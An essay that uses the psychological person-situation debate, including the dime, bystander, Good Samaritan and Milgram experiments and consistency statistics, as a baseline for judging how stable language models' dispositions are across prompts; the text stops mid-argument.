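# Are language models' dispositions less stable than people's? The person-situation debate as a baseline

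## What is being compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behave differently depending on the text they receive. A model asked to divide ten dollars with a stranger might share the money equally under one prompt and keep everything under another that differs by a sentence or two. People also give more in some settings than in others, and psychologists and philosophers have argued for more than half a century about whether human conduct comes from lasting character or from the circumstances of the moment. The model's change in behavior therefore doesn't settle whether it has a lasting tendency to be fair, or prove that it differs from a person. A comparison has to examine how much, and in what ways, models' behavior varies beyond what people show.

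The person-situation debate is psychologists' dispute over how stable people's dispositions are. It can serve as a baseline for language models only if its terms mean the same thing for models as for people, and it is far from obvious what in a language model corresponds to a person.

### The dictator game

The division of money in the example is the dictator game, a standard experiment in economics. An experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum such as ten dollars. The dictator decides how much of it to give to a second player, from nothing to the whole amount. The second player cannot refuse, bargain or retaliate, and the game ends there. In many versions the players are strangers who never learn each other's names.

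In the dictator game, a dictator who cares only about money gives nothing, so any gift needs another explanation, such as fairness, kindness or a wish to look decent in front of the experimenter. Because the rules leave no room for strategy, the gift is easier to interpret than an offer in the related ultimatum game, where the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. A generous offer there may only be an attempt to avoid rejection. Experimenters can also change one detail of the dictator game at a time, such as how poor the recipient is, how the instructions describe the choice or who is watching, and see whether the gift changes. A model playing the game reads the rules as text and writes down an amount. Unlike a student playing for cash, it usually gains and loses nothing by its answer.

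### Words for character

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when certain conditions hold. A man who snaps at people after a bad night still has that disposition on days when he has slept well. A trait is a disposition that lasts over time and distinguishes a person from others. If a colleague has come early to every meeting for years while most of the office arrives late, punctuality is one of her traits. If everybody in the office came early, we would learn little about her from the same behavior.

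Two further terms, stability and cross-situational consistency, come from the philosopher John Doris. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates them with temperance. Stability means acting similarly whenever the same kind of situation recurs, as when a temperate woman orders modestly each time she goes to a restaurant. Cross-situational consistency means acting in line with a trait across different kinds of situation, as when she is also moderate at home, alone, among friends, and with drink as well as food.

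A global trait shows in many kinds of situation, and a local trait only in a narrow kind. Someone who is honest with the tax office, his wife and his opponents at cards has honesty as a global trait. If he never cheats at cards but inflates his expense claims, his honesty is local. Doris and his fellow philosopher Gilbert Harman, who brought the psychologists' dispute into ethics, accept that most people have local traits but deny that most people have global ones.

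Asking a model the same question in two wordings appears to test its stability. Evidence that people lack global traits is the wrong benchmark for such a test, because even sceptics about human character accept that people have a good deal of stability.

### Mischel's challenge and the reply

In 1968 the American psychologist Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, a critical review of personality research. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, restated the assumption he had attacked, that traits show directly in behaviour, so that a child who is more conscientious than her classmates in one setting will be more conscientious than they are in most others. When psychologists recorded what people did, the rankings kept changing with the setting, and the correlations between settings were low. Mischel blamed the assumption rather than the instruments,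 and Mischel (2009) thought this was why the book distressed so many colleagues. He had written in 1968 that global traits were "excessively crude, gross units" for describing people, by which he meant that a description of a person has to include the situations. Many readers took him to deny that personality exists. Mischel recalled a student who reported that a state licensing examination in psychology had asked which psychologist does not believe in personality, and that the correct answer was Mischel.

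Trait psychologists accepted that people's behavior varies but denied that this refutes the existence of traits. On their account, calling a woman friendly describes how she will generally act over the long run, which a single occasion can't settle. Differences between occasions tend to cancel out when an observer averages over many of them. Consistency also doesn't require acting the same way all the time. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of a personality textbook, gives the example that almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at the motor vehicles office, but the most talkative guest at the party will probably be the most talkative person in the queue too.

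Mischel granted that averages of this kind reveal real and lasting differences between people, but he objected that they discard information about how each person's behaviour varies with the situation. Suppose two men have the same average level of aggression, but one bullies people he has power over and charms people who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. If each man's pattern recurs whenever he is observed, it is a fact about him that the average hides. A person's lasting profile of which situations bring out which behaviour is called an if-then pattern. Either man would do badly on a test of cross-situational consistency, yet an acquaintance could predict him rather well. So before calling a model erratic, one should check whether its variation has a pattern that repeats.

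Situationism is the view that situations explain behavior better than global traits do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very few psychologists today would accept the claims the movement made at its height, although philosophers revived the argument starting in the late 1990s.

### Person and situation in a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, they use an enormous collection of books, articles, code and conversations to adjust the weights until the network predicts well how a text continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting network to an author, because predicting what people in a story will do next requires some model of what they want and believe. In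 post-training, developers give the network dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the weights further to make the Assistant's replies helpful and accurate. On this view, users interact mainly with the Assistant, whose replies the network writes. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, are unsure how complete this view is.

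The operator, the company or person who deploys a trained model, usually writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts. The prompt may include a persona, which is a description of a character for the model to play, such as a stern tax adviser. A trained model together with its system prompt is a configured model.

The trained weights, the configured model and the persona could each be treated as the person. The weights are a candidate because they ordinarily stay fixed from one conversation to the next, and the persona because it is what the user seems to meet. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) separates a recognisable character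 from whatever bears it. Another model can imitate Claude's manner, and Claude can drop that manner on instruction, so either the character or the model can change while the other stays the same. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) uses "person" for a representation inside the network, a pattern of activity that accompanies, for instance, agreeable replies and that researchers can strengthen or weaken. It uses "situation" for the concrete scenario the model responds to.

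Whether a change in a model's behavior counts as inconsistency depends on where one draws the line between person and situation. Suppose a model shares ten dollars fairly, but keeps the money when its system prompt includes the sentence "You are a ruthless trader". If the weights are the person, that sentence is part of the situation, and one line of text was enough to stop the model from acting fairly. If the person is the model together with its system prompt, the sentence has produced a different person, and the result is no more evidence of instability than two strangers giving different amounts.

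A model's disposition can be harder to separate from its situation than a person's, because both can reach the model as text in the same prompt, while a person's upbringing and current circumstances reach them by different routes. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models' personality scores shift with context, uses a prompt template with two slots. One holds a preset personality, which represents the model's internal disposition. The other holds the situation, which is a place or a life event, such as a bar or the loss of a job. This split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the prompt itself requires it. *PTCBENCH* also notes that personality in deployed systems can emerge from the model, its instructions, its stored memory and the conversation together.

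A situation includes the task (dividing money or filling in a questionnaire), its wording, and the other party, who may be a friend, a stranger or another program. It is harder to say when two situations are of the same kind, and this problem is an old one. The reviewer of Doris's book *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that Doris gives no satisfactory account of what a situation is. Mischel thought we should expect similar behaviour from a person only in situations that have the same meaning for that person. Experimenters can often guess that meaning from their own experience. They have much less to go on with a model, which may respond quite differently to two wordings that any human reader would treat as equivalent. Such a difference could explain a change in behaviour, but it could also be used to excuse any change, so whoever offers this explanation should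 have evidence beyond the change itself.

Sampling randomness is another source of variation, and it belongs to neither side. At each step the network produces probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same configured model can therefore answer the same text differently on a second run. Many systems have a setting, the temperature, that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

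The effect can be large. Suppose a model shares equally in 70 percent of runs and keeps everything in the other 30 percent, whichever of two prompts it receives. A tester who runs each prompt once will see two different answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the choice of prompt makes no difference. Repeating each prompt many times and comparing the frequencies avoids this mistake. Yu and his co-authors averaged five runs when they measured their models' personality scores under neutral conditions, and the scores hardly varied. A close choice about money may vary more. People can't be retested in the same way, because someone who plays the game a second time remembers the first.

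### Three questions that run together

The claim that models are less stable than people could mean any of three things: that models' behaviour shifts more on average when the situation changes, that differences between individual models persist less through the change, or that the shifts are less responsive to good reasons.

A hypothetical example shows how the first two can differ. Three people play the dictator game with ten dollars in one setting and then in another, and the second setting could have either of two outcomes.

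| Player | Gift in the first setting | Second setting, if all give less | Second setting, if the order flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $5 | $4 | $1 |
| Ben | $3 | $2 | $3 |
| Cara | $1 | $0 | $5 |

Suppose that, of three players, Ann gives the most in one setting and Cara the least, and the average gift is three dollars. If everyone gives less in a second setting, the average falls to two dollars but the order stays the same. If the order flips instead, the average stays at three dollars, and nobody could have used the first setting to predict who would be generous in the second. Psychologists measure how well individual differences persist with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in behaviour that lies between persons rather than within them. Most of the variation lies between the players when everyone gives less, but none of it does when the order flips, because each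 player then averages three dollars across the two settings. Someone testing a single model can measure the average shift but not lasting differences between individuals, because there is only one individual.

Neither number shows whether the change made sense. A dictator who gives more on learning that the recipient cannot pay the rent has responded to a reason, while one who gives more because the instructions are in blue ink has responded to a morally irrelevant feature. Such a feature is a detail of a situation that may change conduct but gives no reason to act differently. The philosophers' complaint about human character is largely that people seem to help or not help because of such details. The distinction also limits how much consistency is desirable. Mischel thought that people do better when they make fine distinctions among situations, and Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and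 Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, objected that situationist experiments look for stereotyped behaviour isolated from how people reason. A model that splits the money evenly with both a millionaire and a hungry child would be consistent, but few people would call it fair for that reason.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) points out that many moral benchmarks for language models assume stable values or traits. Testing that assumption means varying details that should not matter, which requires first deciding which details those are. Blue ink clearly should not matter, but an operator's instruction to maximise profit is harder to classify, because a human employee playing a game with her employer's money has a reason to keep more of it than she would keep of her own.

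## What the situationist experiments show about human character

Gilbert Harman and John Doris built their case against global traits on experiments where a small change in circumstances altered how people treated somebody in trouble. In *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris takes compassion as his test case, partly because psychologists had reported more than 1,000 studies of helping between 1962 and 1982. Ordinary morality also demands compassion of everybody. Most people would think worse of a neighbour who stepped over an injured man to avoid being late, though few would think worse of him for not running into a burning house.

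### Four experiments

In 1972 the psychologists Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin-return slot of a shopping plaza's public telephone for some callers and left the slot empty for others. As each caller walked away, a woman working for the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 helped her (88 percent). Of the 25 who had found nothing, one did (4 percent). Many of the callers who didn't help trod on the papers. Isen and Levin thought that the dime had put people in a good mood and that a good mood makes people helpful.

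In Latané and Rodin's 1969 "lady in distress" experiment, students at Columbia University came for what they thought was a market research survey. A young woman gave them questionnaires and went behind a curtain, and they then heard a crash and cries of pain. The cries were recorded, but fewer than 5 percent of the students suspected this. Of the students waiting alone, 70 percent offered help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger whom the experimenters had told to do nothing. Latané and Rodin also paired students who did not know each other. Somebody helped in 40 percent of these pairs, compared with the 91 percent (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) expected if each student had been as ready to help as a student alone.

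Darley and Batson (1973) recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary, most of whom were presumably training for work that largely involves helping people. Each student filled in questionnaires in one building and then walked to another to give a short talk. Before the walk, the experimenters told some students that they were a little early, some that they were on time and some that they were late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, apparently in distress. Sixty-three percent of the students who were told they were early helped him, compared with 45 percent of those told they were on time and 10 percent of those told they were late.

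The fourth experiment is about harming another person. Stanley Milgram ran many versions of it at Yale University between 1960 and 1963, with about 1,000 people from the New Haven area. The participant, as "teacher", read a word test to a "learner" in another room and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, 15 volts stronger each time, up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the version called experiment five, a recording of the learner complained of heart trouble and demanded release at 150 volts, screamed in agony at 270, and fell silent after 330. Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter gave a series of prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of the 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) went on to 450 volts. People Milgram asked to predict the result expected at most 1 or 2 percent to do so.

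### The argument in steps

Harman and Doris's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs and Doris and Stich (2012), in *As a Matter of Fact*, restate, goes roughly like this:

1. A person who has compassion as a global trait acts compassionately in many kinds of situation that call for it, including some that make it slightly harder.
2. So if most people had this trait, most participants in a well-designed experiment would act compassionately, whichever minor detail the experimenter varied.
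3. In fact, minor details often decide what most participants do.
4. Everyday life puts each person in situations that differ in many such details.
5. So most people's conduct probably varies too much for them to have compassion as a global trait.
6. The same probably goes for the other traditional virtues, which makes trouble for any moral theory that assumes most people have them. The main target is virtue ethics in the tradition of Aristotle, which puts character at the centre of morality.

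The conclusion is about most people, and Doris allows that a few may be truly virtuous. The local traits he grants to everyone else can be very narrow. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) imagines someone who reliably picks up dropped papers after finding a dime and reliably leaves them after finding an empty slot. Doris would credit this person with the local trait of being "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". Harman went further in 1999, writing that there may be no such thing as character, though he later qualified this.

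The fourth step is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it because the experimenters observed each participant only once, so they could not see whether the same person would act differently on another occasion. Doris admits this, and also that few studies follow individuals through many different situations. His inference from the group results to individual inconsistency is therefore indirect.

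Still, group results set an upper limit on how consistent individuals can be. Suppose the callers who found a dime were, as a group, just like those who didn't. Then about 88 percent of such people help after finding a dime and about 4 percent help without one. Even if everyone in the 4 percent would also have helped with the dime, that leaves 84 percent who help only because of the dime. The same subtraction works for the other helping studies, including one that Doris and Stich cite by Mathews and Canon (1975), in which an apparently injured man dropped some books, either at normal noise levels or with a power lawnmower running nearby.

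| What varied | Helped in the easier setting | Helped in the harder setting | Smallest share of people for whom the detail decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a dime | 88% | 4% | 84% |
| Lawnmower noise | 80% | 15% | 65% |
| A passive stranger | 70% | 7% | 63% |
| Being late | 63% | 10% | 53% |

These proportions are rough when the groups are as small as those in the telephone experiment. They also don't show whether the people who are less likely to help when it's noisy are the same people who are less likely to help when they're in a hurry. A man might ignore an accident beside a noisy lawnmower and still be more helpful than his friends in nearly every other setting. So the experiments are much better evidence that behavior depends on minor circumstances than that people don't differ in lasting ways.

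Doris adds that personality tests have done poorly at predicting who helps. Darley and Batson found little relation between the kind of religiosity a seminarian reported and whether he stopped to help. Milgram's obedient participants scored somewhat higher on a scale of authoritarian attitudes, but Milgram described the relationship as "not very strong". Doris calls the results as a whole equivocal, which seems right. It is hard to predict a single act from any questionnaire, so we can't conclude much from a weak result here.

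### Why it matters that the causes were trivial

Doris and Stich acknowledge that circumstances unsurprisingly influence people, but they find it telling how slight the influences are compared with the failures they cause. Upton describes the change that experimenters typically introduce as seemingly innocuous both morally and motivationally. A morally innocuous detail is morally irrelevant, whereas a motivationally innocuous detail is one we wouldn't expect to tempt or frighten anyone much. A million-dollar bribe is morally but not motivationally innocuous, since it is no good reason to leave an injured man lying in the road but is a powerful temptation to do so. Someone who takes the bribe shows only that a powerful temptation can overcome his compassion, whereas someone who leaves the man because of a lawnmower shows that a trivial influence can.

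By this measure, some of the experiments support the situationists more than others. The dime and the lawnmower support them most clearly, since neither has any bearing on whether a stranger needs help. Being late is some reason to hurry, because someone is waiting, but it is a weak one when a man may be ill. The passive stranger is harder to classify, because if the person next to you hears a crash and carries on with his questionnaire, his calm is some evidence that nothing serious has happened. The students who didn't help in Latané and Rodin's experiment said they were unsure what had happened or had decided it wasn't serious.

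Milgram's experimenter was a substantial influence on participants. Doris replies that he stayed polite and threatened nobody, so the pressure was still out of proportion to what people did. Comparing versions of Milgram's experiment gives better evidence. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, full obedience fell from 65 percent to 21 percent. The experimenter's location doesn't affect the learner's pain, so it gives no reason to shock the learner more or less. When participants could choose the voltage themselves, 3 percent went to the maximum, which makes it hard to believe that Milgram's participants were mostly sadists.

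### Were the experiments sound?

The dime study is Harman and Doris's clearest case, but also one of their weakest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes problems replicating it, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. A follow-up experiment with dimes, *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, used an apparently lost letter in place of the dropped papers. Weyant and Clark (1976), in *Dimes and Helping*, repeated the follow-up and found that people who had found a dime posted the letter no more often than people who hadn't. They did not test the original result with the dropped papers. But the original study had only 41 callers, so its gap of 84 percentage points is a poor estimate of how much finding a dime affects helping.

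The broader claim that good mood promotes helping has better support. *Altruism*, a section of a psychology textbook, ranks the finding that happy people are helpful people among the most consistent in psychology. Doris cites field studies in which shoppers near a fragrant bakery or coffee shop were more willing to change a dollar bill than shoppers near a dry goods store, though the smell, like finding a dime, has no bearing on whether someone should help.

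Bystanders also reduce helping outside the laboratory, though by less. Latané and Dabbs (1975) had assistants drop coins or pencils on 1,497 elevator rides in three cities. Passengers alone with the assistant helped 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when five others were present, as the *Altruism* section reports. In Latané and Rodin's laboratory experiment, helping fell from 70 percent among people who were alone to 7 percent among those with a stranger who had been told to sit still.

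Milgram's critics suspected that participants had seen through the deception or trusted that a university would not let anyone come to harm. Doris answers the first suspicion by pointing to their distress. Participants sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, which people who had seen through the deception would be unlikely to do. He also cites Sheridan and King (1972), who had participants give real shocks to a puppy, which barked and howled, and found that 77 percent obeyed to the end. Replications with human "learners" found obedience rates of 85 percent in Germany and 63 percent in Jordan. Trust in the experimenter is harder to rule out. Ring and colleagues (1970) replaced the calm experimenter with one who mopped his brow and seemed surprised, and 91 percent of participants still obeyed, so if trust explains the result, it persisted even when the experimenter seemed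 unsettled.

Harman and Doris also cite the simulated prison in which Zimbardo and his colleagues had students play guards and prisoners. That experiment has held up less well. Critics have called for textbooks to drop it, and the situationist argument is stronger without it.

In a more general version of the complaint, *Errors about errors* (2002), by the philosopher Sreenivasan, accepts the data but argues that the experimental situations are inadequate tests of whether a person has a given trait. Doris replies to such complaints that he relies on a pattern across many studies, and that a critic who calls the laboratory artificial has to show that slight influences are weaker outside it. It is unclear, for example, why a dime would have an unusually strong effect at a shopping plaza. His reply is decent on the direction of the effects but weaker on their size, because a pattern of studies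 with small samples and striking results can easily exaggerate the typical effect.

Philpot and colleagues (2019) looked at what bystanders do when no experimenter is present. They analysed 219 street-camera recordings of aggressive behaviour in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the incidents. On average, each recording showed 16.29 bystanders, of whom 3.76 intervened.

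This is good news for victims and goes against the picture of crowds that stand and watch. It is weaker evidence about individuals. Dividing the two averages suggests that less than a quarter of those present intervened. Somebody in a large enough group will usually act even if each person is unlikely to. If 16 people each had an independent 14 percent chance of intervening, at least one would do so in about 91 percent of incidents. The recordings also can't show whether the same bystanders would have acted if they had been alone, late for work or near a noisy lawnmower, because nobody varied those conditions. Philpot and colleagues also didn't follow anyone from one incident to the next. Their study therefore doesn't refute the third step of the argument, but it does give a reason not to treat human indifference as the normal outcome.

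### Competing virtues and embarrassment

Perhaps the participants had compassion, but another virtue outweighed it. Milgram's teachers may have valued obedience to a legitimate authority, and the Columbia students may have trusted the judgment of the person beside them. In that case, the participants had virtues but ranked them badly.

Doris considers a version of this explanation for the seminarians, who might have felt an obligation to the experimenter. He finds it hard to believe that they felt a strong one, since they were volunteers earning $2.50 from someone they had just met. If obedience outweighed compassion in Milgram's laboratory because the experimenter's authority was legitimate, that authority should have mattered about as much when he gave instructions by telephone. And no virtue gives a caller a reason to leave the papers on the ground because the coin slot was empty. Competing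 virtues can explain why people did the wrong thing in a given setting, but they don't easily explain why irrelevant details determined which virtue people acted on.

In 2005, the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver objected to explaining behaviour by "situational forces", as though beliefs and motives had nothing to do with it. They argued instead that people in these experiments were confused about what was going on and afraid of embarrassing themselves, and had little idea how strong that fear was. Rushing behind a curtain to rescue a woman who turns out to be fine is embarrassing, and so is telling a scientist in his own laboratory that he is behaving monstrously.

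This is probably right about several of the experiments, though it fits the late seminarians less well. But it weakens the situationists' conclusion less than one might expect, because if fear of looking silly can stop people from helping somebody in pain, they are not very compassionate. Sabini and Silver accept that features of the situation that don't matter morally in themselves affected what people did. Doris says that situationism leaves room for motives and other inner states, and he denies only that they add up to robust virtues.

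Their explanation changes how we should expect behavior to vary. Fear of embarrassment can affect people at work, in a shop and on the street, so it may itself be a global trait, though not a virtuous one. The philosopher Christian Miller has argued that most people have mixed traits of this sort, which are broad but neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. If so, someone who knew what embarrassed a particular person could predict a good deal of that person's apparently erratic conduct, much as they could from an if-then pattern.

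### Rare virtues and responsive ones

Defenders of virtue ethics most often reply that virtue is rare and that the tradition always held this. DePaul thinks the results would not have troubled Plato much, because Plato would have predicted almost exactly these results. Aristotle wrote that most people obey fear rather than shame. A theory of what a good person is like need not imply that many people are good.

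Doris has two answers. He says the experiments required only minimal decency, such as picking up papers or checking on a man in a doorway, and not heroism. He also argues that the reply takes away much of the appeal of virtue ethics. Its defenders presented it as a realistic account of how people develop and why they act as they do, and it can't be that if it describes almost nobody. He concedes that it may survive as an account of an ideal to aim at.

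Philosophers who defend virtue ethics by replying that virtue is rare agree with the situationists that most people's decency depends on slight circumstances. That point matters for a comparison with machines, whichever side is right about virtue ethics. Showing that a language model falls short of Plato's just man does not show that it does worse than the people at the shopping plaza.

Rachana Kamtekar's reply disputes what consistency is. She defends an Aristotelian view on which a virtue is a disposition to judge, feel and act appropriately in one's situation, and working out what the situation calls for takes practical wisdom. On this view, a person's acts have to be consistent with her own values, goals and plans. An observer who doesn't know these may think someone fickle for lending money to one friend and not another, when she refused the second because she knows he gambles.

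Kamtekar is right that variation in behavior proves nothing by itself, and the situationists don't really deny it. They answer that the experiments varied things no sensible outlook would respond to. We can imagine values that make sense of a seminarian's hurry, but it is hard to imagine values that make sense of helping someone because you found a dime. Doris also argues that the ability to see what a situation calls for depends on circumstances. Darley and Batson reported that some hurried students never perceived the man in the doorway as a moral matter at all. These students missed what practical wisdom is supposed to notice, so they never weighed his needs against their appointment.

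### A standard for judging variation

Both sides of the dispute can use the standard that conduct counts against a person's character if it changes with morally irrelevant features, but not if it changes with reasons. The evidence against character is stronger when the irrelevant feature is also a weak temptation, so a change in conduct caused by finding a dime is stronger evidence than one caused by a bribe. The standard doesn't depend on Aristotle. Badhwar's *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* points out that almost every ethical theory requires people to act for the right reasons, so evidence that they mostly don't would be a problem for all of those theories.

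To apply it, one can ask whether the person could openly offer the detail as a justification. "I was late for a talk" is a poor excuse for leaving a man in a doorway, but lateness could excuse somebody in other cases, while "I had not found a dime" could not. Some details, such as the stranger who sits still, will remain in dispute because they give a little information about what is happening as well as creating social pressure to do nothing.

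Some conduct also fails the same standard because it doesn't change. In Milgram's experiment five, 14 of the 40 participants refused to go on, six of them at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders at that point, and participants stopped there or one switch later. A compassionate person should change course when the man in the next room asks to be released, so the 26 who went on to 450 volts deserve no credit for being the most consistent participants.

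A language model that shares less money because its prompt mentions the weather is like the callers who were less likely to help after finding no coin in the pay phone's slot. Researchers have begun to test models with distractions of this kind. Many people fail such tests too, so one failure doesn't distinguish a model from people.

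## How to measure the consistency of people's behaviour

Researchers have to observe the same people several times to find out whether individuals are consistent, which the experiments with dimes and lawnmowers could not show. They then have to choose a statistic to summarise the observations, and psychologists have argued about which one to use since the 1920s. Several are now in use, and the same people can look erratic on one measure and very steady on another.

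### Schoolchildren with an answer key

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and reported the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). In one kind of test, the children handed in a written exercise. The researchers secretly copied the papers, then returned them with an answer key and asked the children to mark their own work. They then compared each marked paper with its copy to see who had changed answers. Other tests used party games, athletic contests and homework. Because the same children took several tests, Hartshorne and May could check whether those who cheated on one also cheated on another.

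Hartshorne and May measured the consistency of children's honesty with the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that a child's score on the first predicts her score on the second exactly, while 0 means that the first score is no help. Hartshorne and May found correlations of only around 0.20 between one test of honesty and another. Suppose the scores on both tests follow bell curves and we pick two children at random. With a correlation of 0.20, the child who was more honest on the first test will also be more honest on the second about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of habits tied to particular situations, and situationists have cited them ever since.

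The figure of 0.20 describes the cross-situational consistency of single acts, and it comes from observed conduct rather than questionnaires. But single acts can correlate weakly even when everyone's behaviour fits a single ranking from most to least honest. For example, suppose 100 children take two tests that record only whether a child cheated. On the test with a strong temptation, 80 cheat. On the test with a weak temptation, only 20 cheat, all of them among the 80. Their behaviour fits a single ranking, yet the correlation is only 0.25, because two yes-or-no tests can't correlate strongly if they differ a lot in difficulty. How far this affected Hartshorne and May's results depends on which tests they paired and how they scored them, but researchers who classify acts simply as fair or unfair should check for it.

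### The ceiling of 0.30

Mischel's 1968 review, which covered Hartshorne and May's work, reported correlations between people's personality test scores and their behaviour, and between their behaviour in one situation and in another. Correlations of both kinds seldom exceeded about 0.30, a limit the psychologist Richard Nisbett later raised to 0.40. Only the correlation between situations measures consistency directly, because a bad questionnaire lowers the other even if people are completely consistent.

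Whether a correlation of 0.30 or 0.40 is small depends on what it is used for. Squaring it gives the share of variance that one measure explains in the other, and the results, 9 and 16 percent, look small. David Funder, who wrote the W. W. Norton textbook, prefers to convert the correlation into a rate of correct predictions. If a trait score correlates at 0.40 with success in a training program, an employer who uses it to predict who will succeed will be right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. This assumes that half the candidates succeed and that the score divides them into two equal groups. If the trait and success are both graded scores that follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people will also do better in the program about 63 percent of the time. Either level of accuracy would save money for an employer with hundreds of applicants,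 but it would not much reassure a shopkeeper deciding whether to leave one particular assistant alone with the till.

The ceiling also combines very different kinds of behaviour. Funder notes that expressive behaviour, such as how loudly people talk or how much they gesture, tends to be consistent across situations, while behaviour aimed at a goal, such as impressing somebody, depends more on the situation. So a person's manner may be a poor guide to how consistently she treats others.

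### Averaging many acts

The trait psychologist Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that Mischel's figures came mostly from single acts, and that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single question is a poor exam. As he averaged each person's behaviour over more occasions, the averages became much more reliable.

A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 gives the size of the improvement. If single acts correlate with one another at r, an average of k acts has a reliability of

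kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where reliability means the correlation we would expect between that average and another average of k similar acts by the same people.

The formula follows from splitting the variance in single acts into two parts. If acts correlate at 0.20, lasting differences between people account for 20 percent of the variance, and everything that changes from act to act accounts for the other 80 percent. Averaging 20 acts doesn't change the 20 percent, because a person's lasting level is present in every act. It divides the 80 percent by 20, leaving 4 percent, because independent variations tend to cancel. Lasting differences therefore account for 20/24, or 0.83, of the variance in the averages. The formula gives the same answer: 20 × 0.20 / (1 + 19 × 0.20) = 4 / 4.8 = 0.83.

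One act still predicts another at 0.20, however many acts we have averaged elsewhere. Even a very good average is a limited guide to a person's next act:

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with a single new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The last column never rises above 0.45, the square root of 0.20. If single acts correlate at 0.20, then even perfect knowledge of each person's true average would predict single acts with a correlation of no more than 0.45. This is close to Mischel's ceiling, so he was right about single acts, and his figures are compatible with Epstein's, which were right about behaviour over longer periods.

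Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, followed 42 people over a total of 3,512 occasions, about 84 per person. Their single responses were rarely consistent, but their averages were stable.

The formula assumes that the acts are interchangeable samples of the person's behaviour. If they all come from one kind of situation, the average will be reliable partly because it captures habits specific to that situation. Suppose a general tendency to be punctual accounts for 10 percent of the variance in when people arrive, habits specific to each setting account for 40 percent, and traffic and other passing circumstances account for the remaining 50. Averaging 20 arrivals at work shrinks only the last part, to 2.5 percent of the original variance. Two such averages will correlate at 0.95 (50 / 52.5), but an average of 20 arrivals at work will correlate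 with an average of 20 arrivals at parties at only 0.19 (10 / 52.5).

Averaging over occasions can make people look extremely stable even when their behaviour in one setting barely predicts their behaviour in another. Running one prompt through a language model 20 times and averaging the answers has the same problem, because the average reduces sampling noise but contains no information about other prompts.

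### Situations on the same scale

Variation in behaviour that a trait score leaves unexplained could come from the situation, chance, bad measurement or people responding differently to the same situation. Many situationists were therefore wrong to infer from the low ceiling on trait correlations that situations must be what really matters. To compare persons with situations, researchers had to express the effects of situations as correlations too.

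Funder and Daniel Ozer did this in 1983 for several classic experiments. The correlation here is between which version of the situation participants were in and what they did. If 70 percent of one group help and 30 percent of another group of equal size help, the correlation is 0.40. Ignoring the minus signs, which only show the direction of an effect, Funder and Ozer found:

| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
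|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Hurry | Helping | 0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | 0.38 |
| Nearness of the authority | Obedience | 0.36 |
| Size of a payment | Change of attitude | 0.36 |

The last row comes from Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), who paid students $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was interesting. Those paid $1 came to like the task more.

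These experiments became famous partly because their effects were large. Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota (2003) compiled results from more than 25,000 studies across a century of social psychology and found an average correlation of 0.21. About two-thirds of the effects were between 0.06 and 0.36. The average also includes differences between groups of people, such as women smiling more than men (0.23), so it isn't quite the typical size of a situational effect, which is how Funder uses it.

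The same conversion gives the dime study a correlation of about 0.85, twice as large as any in Funder and Ozer's table. Richard and colleagues put the general effect of good mood on helping at 0.26. Using the dime study to measure how much small details affect people would therefore set the human baseline for inconsistency far too high, and almost any language model would look consistent by comparison.

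Funder and Ozer's comparison refutes the claim that traits are weak predictors of behaviour and situations are strong ones. But I don't think it shows that traits and situations are equally important, because the size of a situational effect depends on which situations the experimenter compares. Whether a fire alarm is ringing has a large effect on whether people leave a building, but making the alarm slightly quieter has none. Correlations between traits and behaviour similarly depend on how varied the people in the sample are.

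The two kinds of correlation don't compete for a fixed total either, as a made-up example with four people shows.

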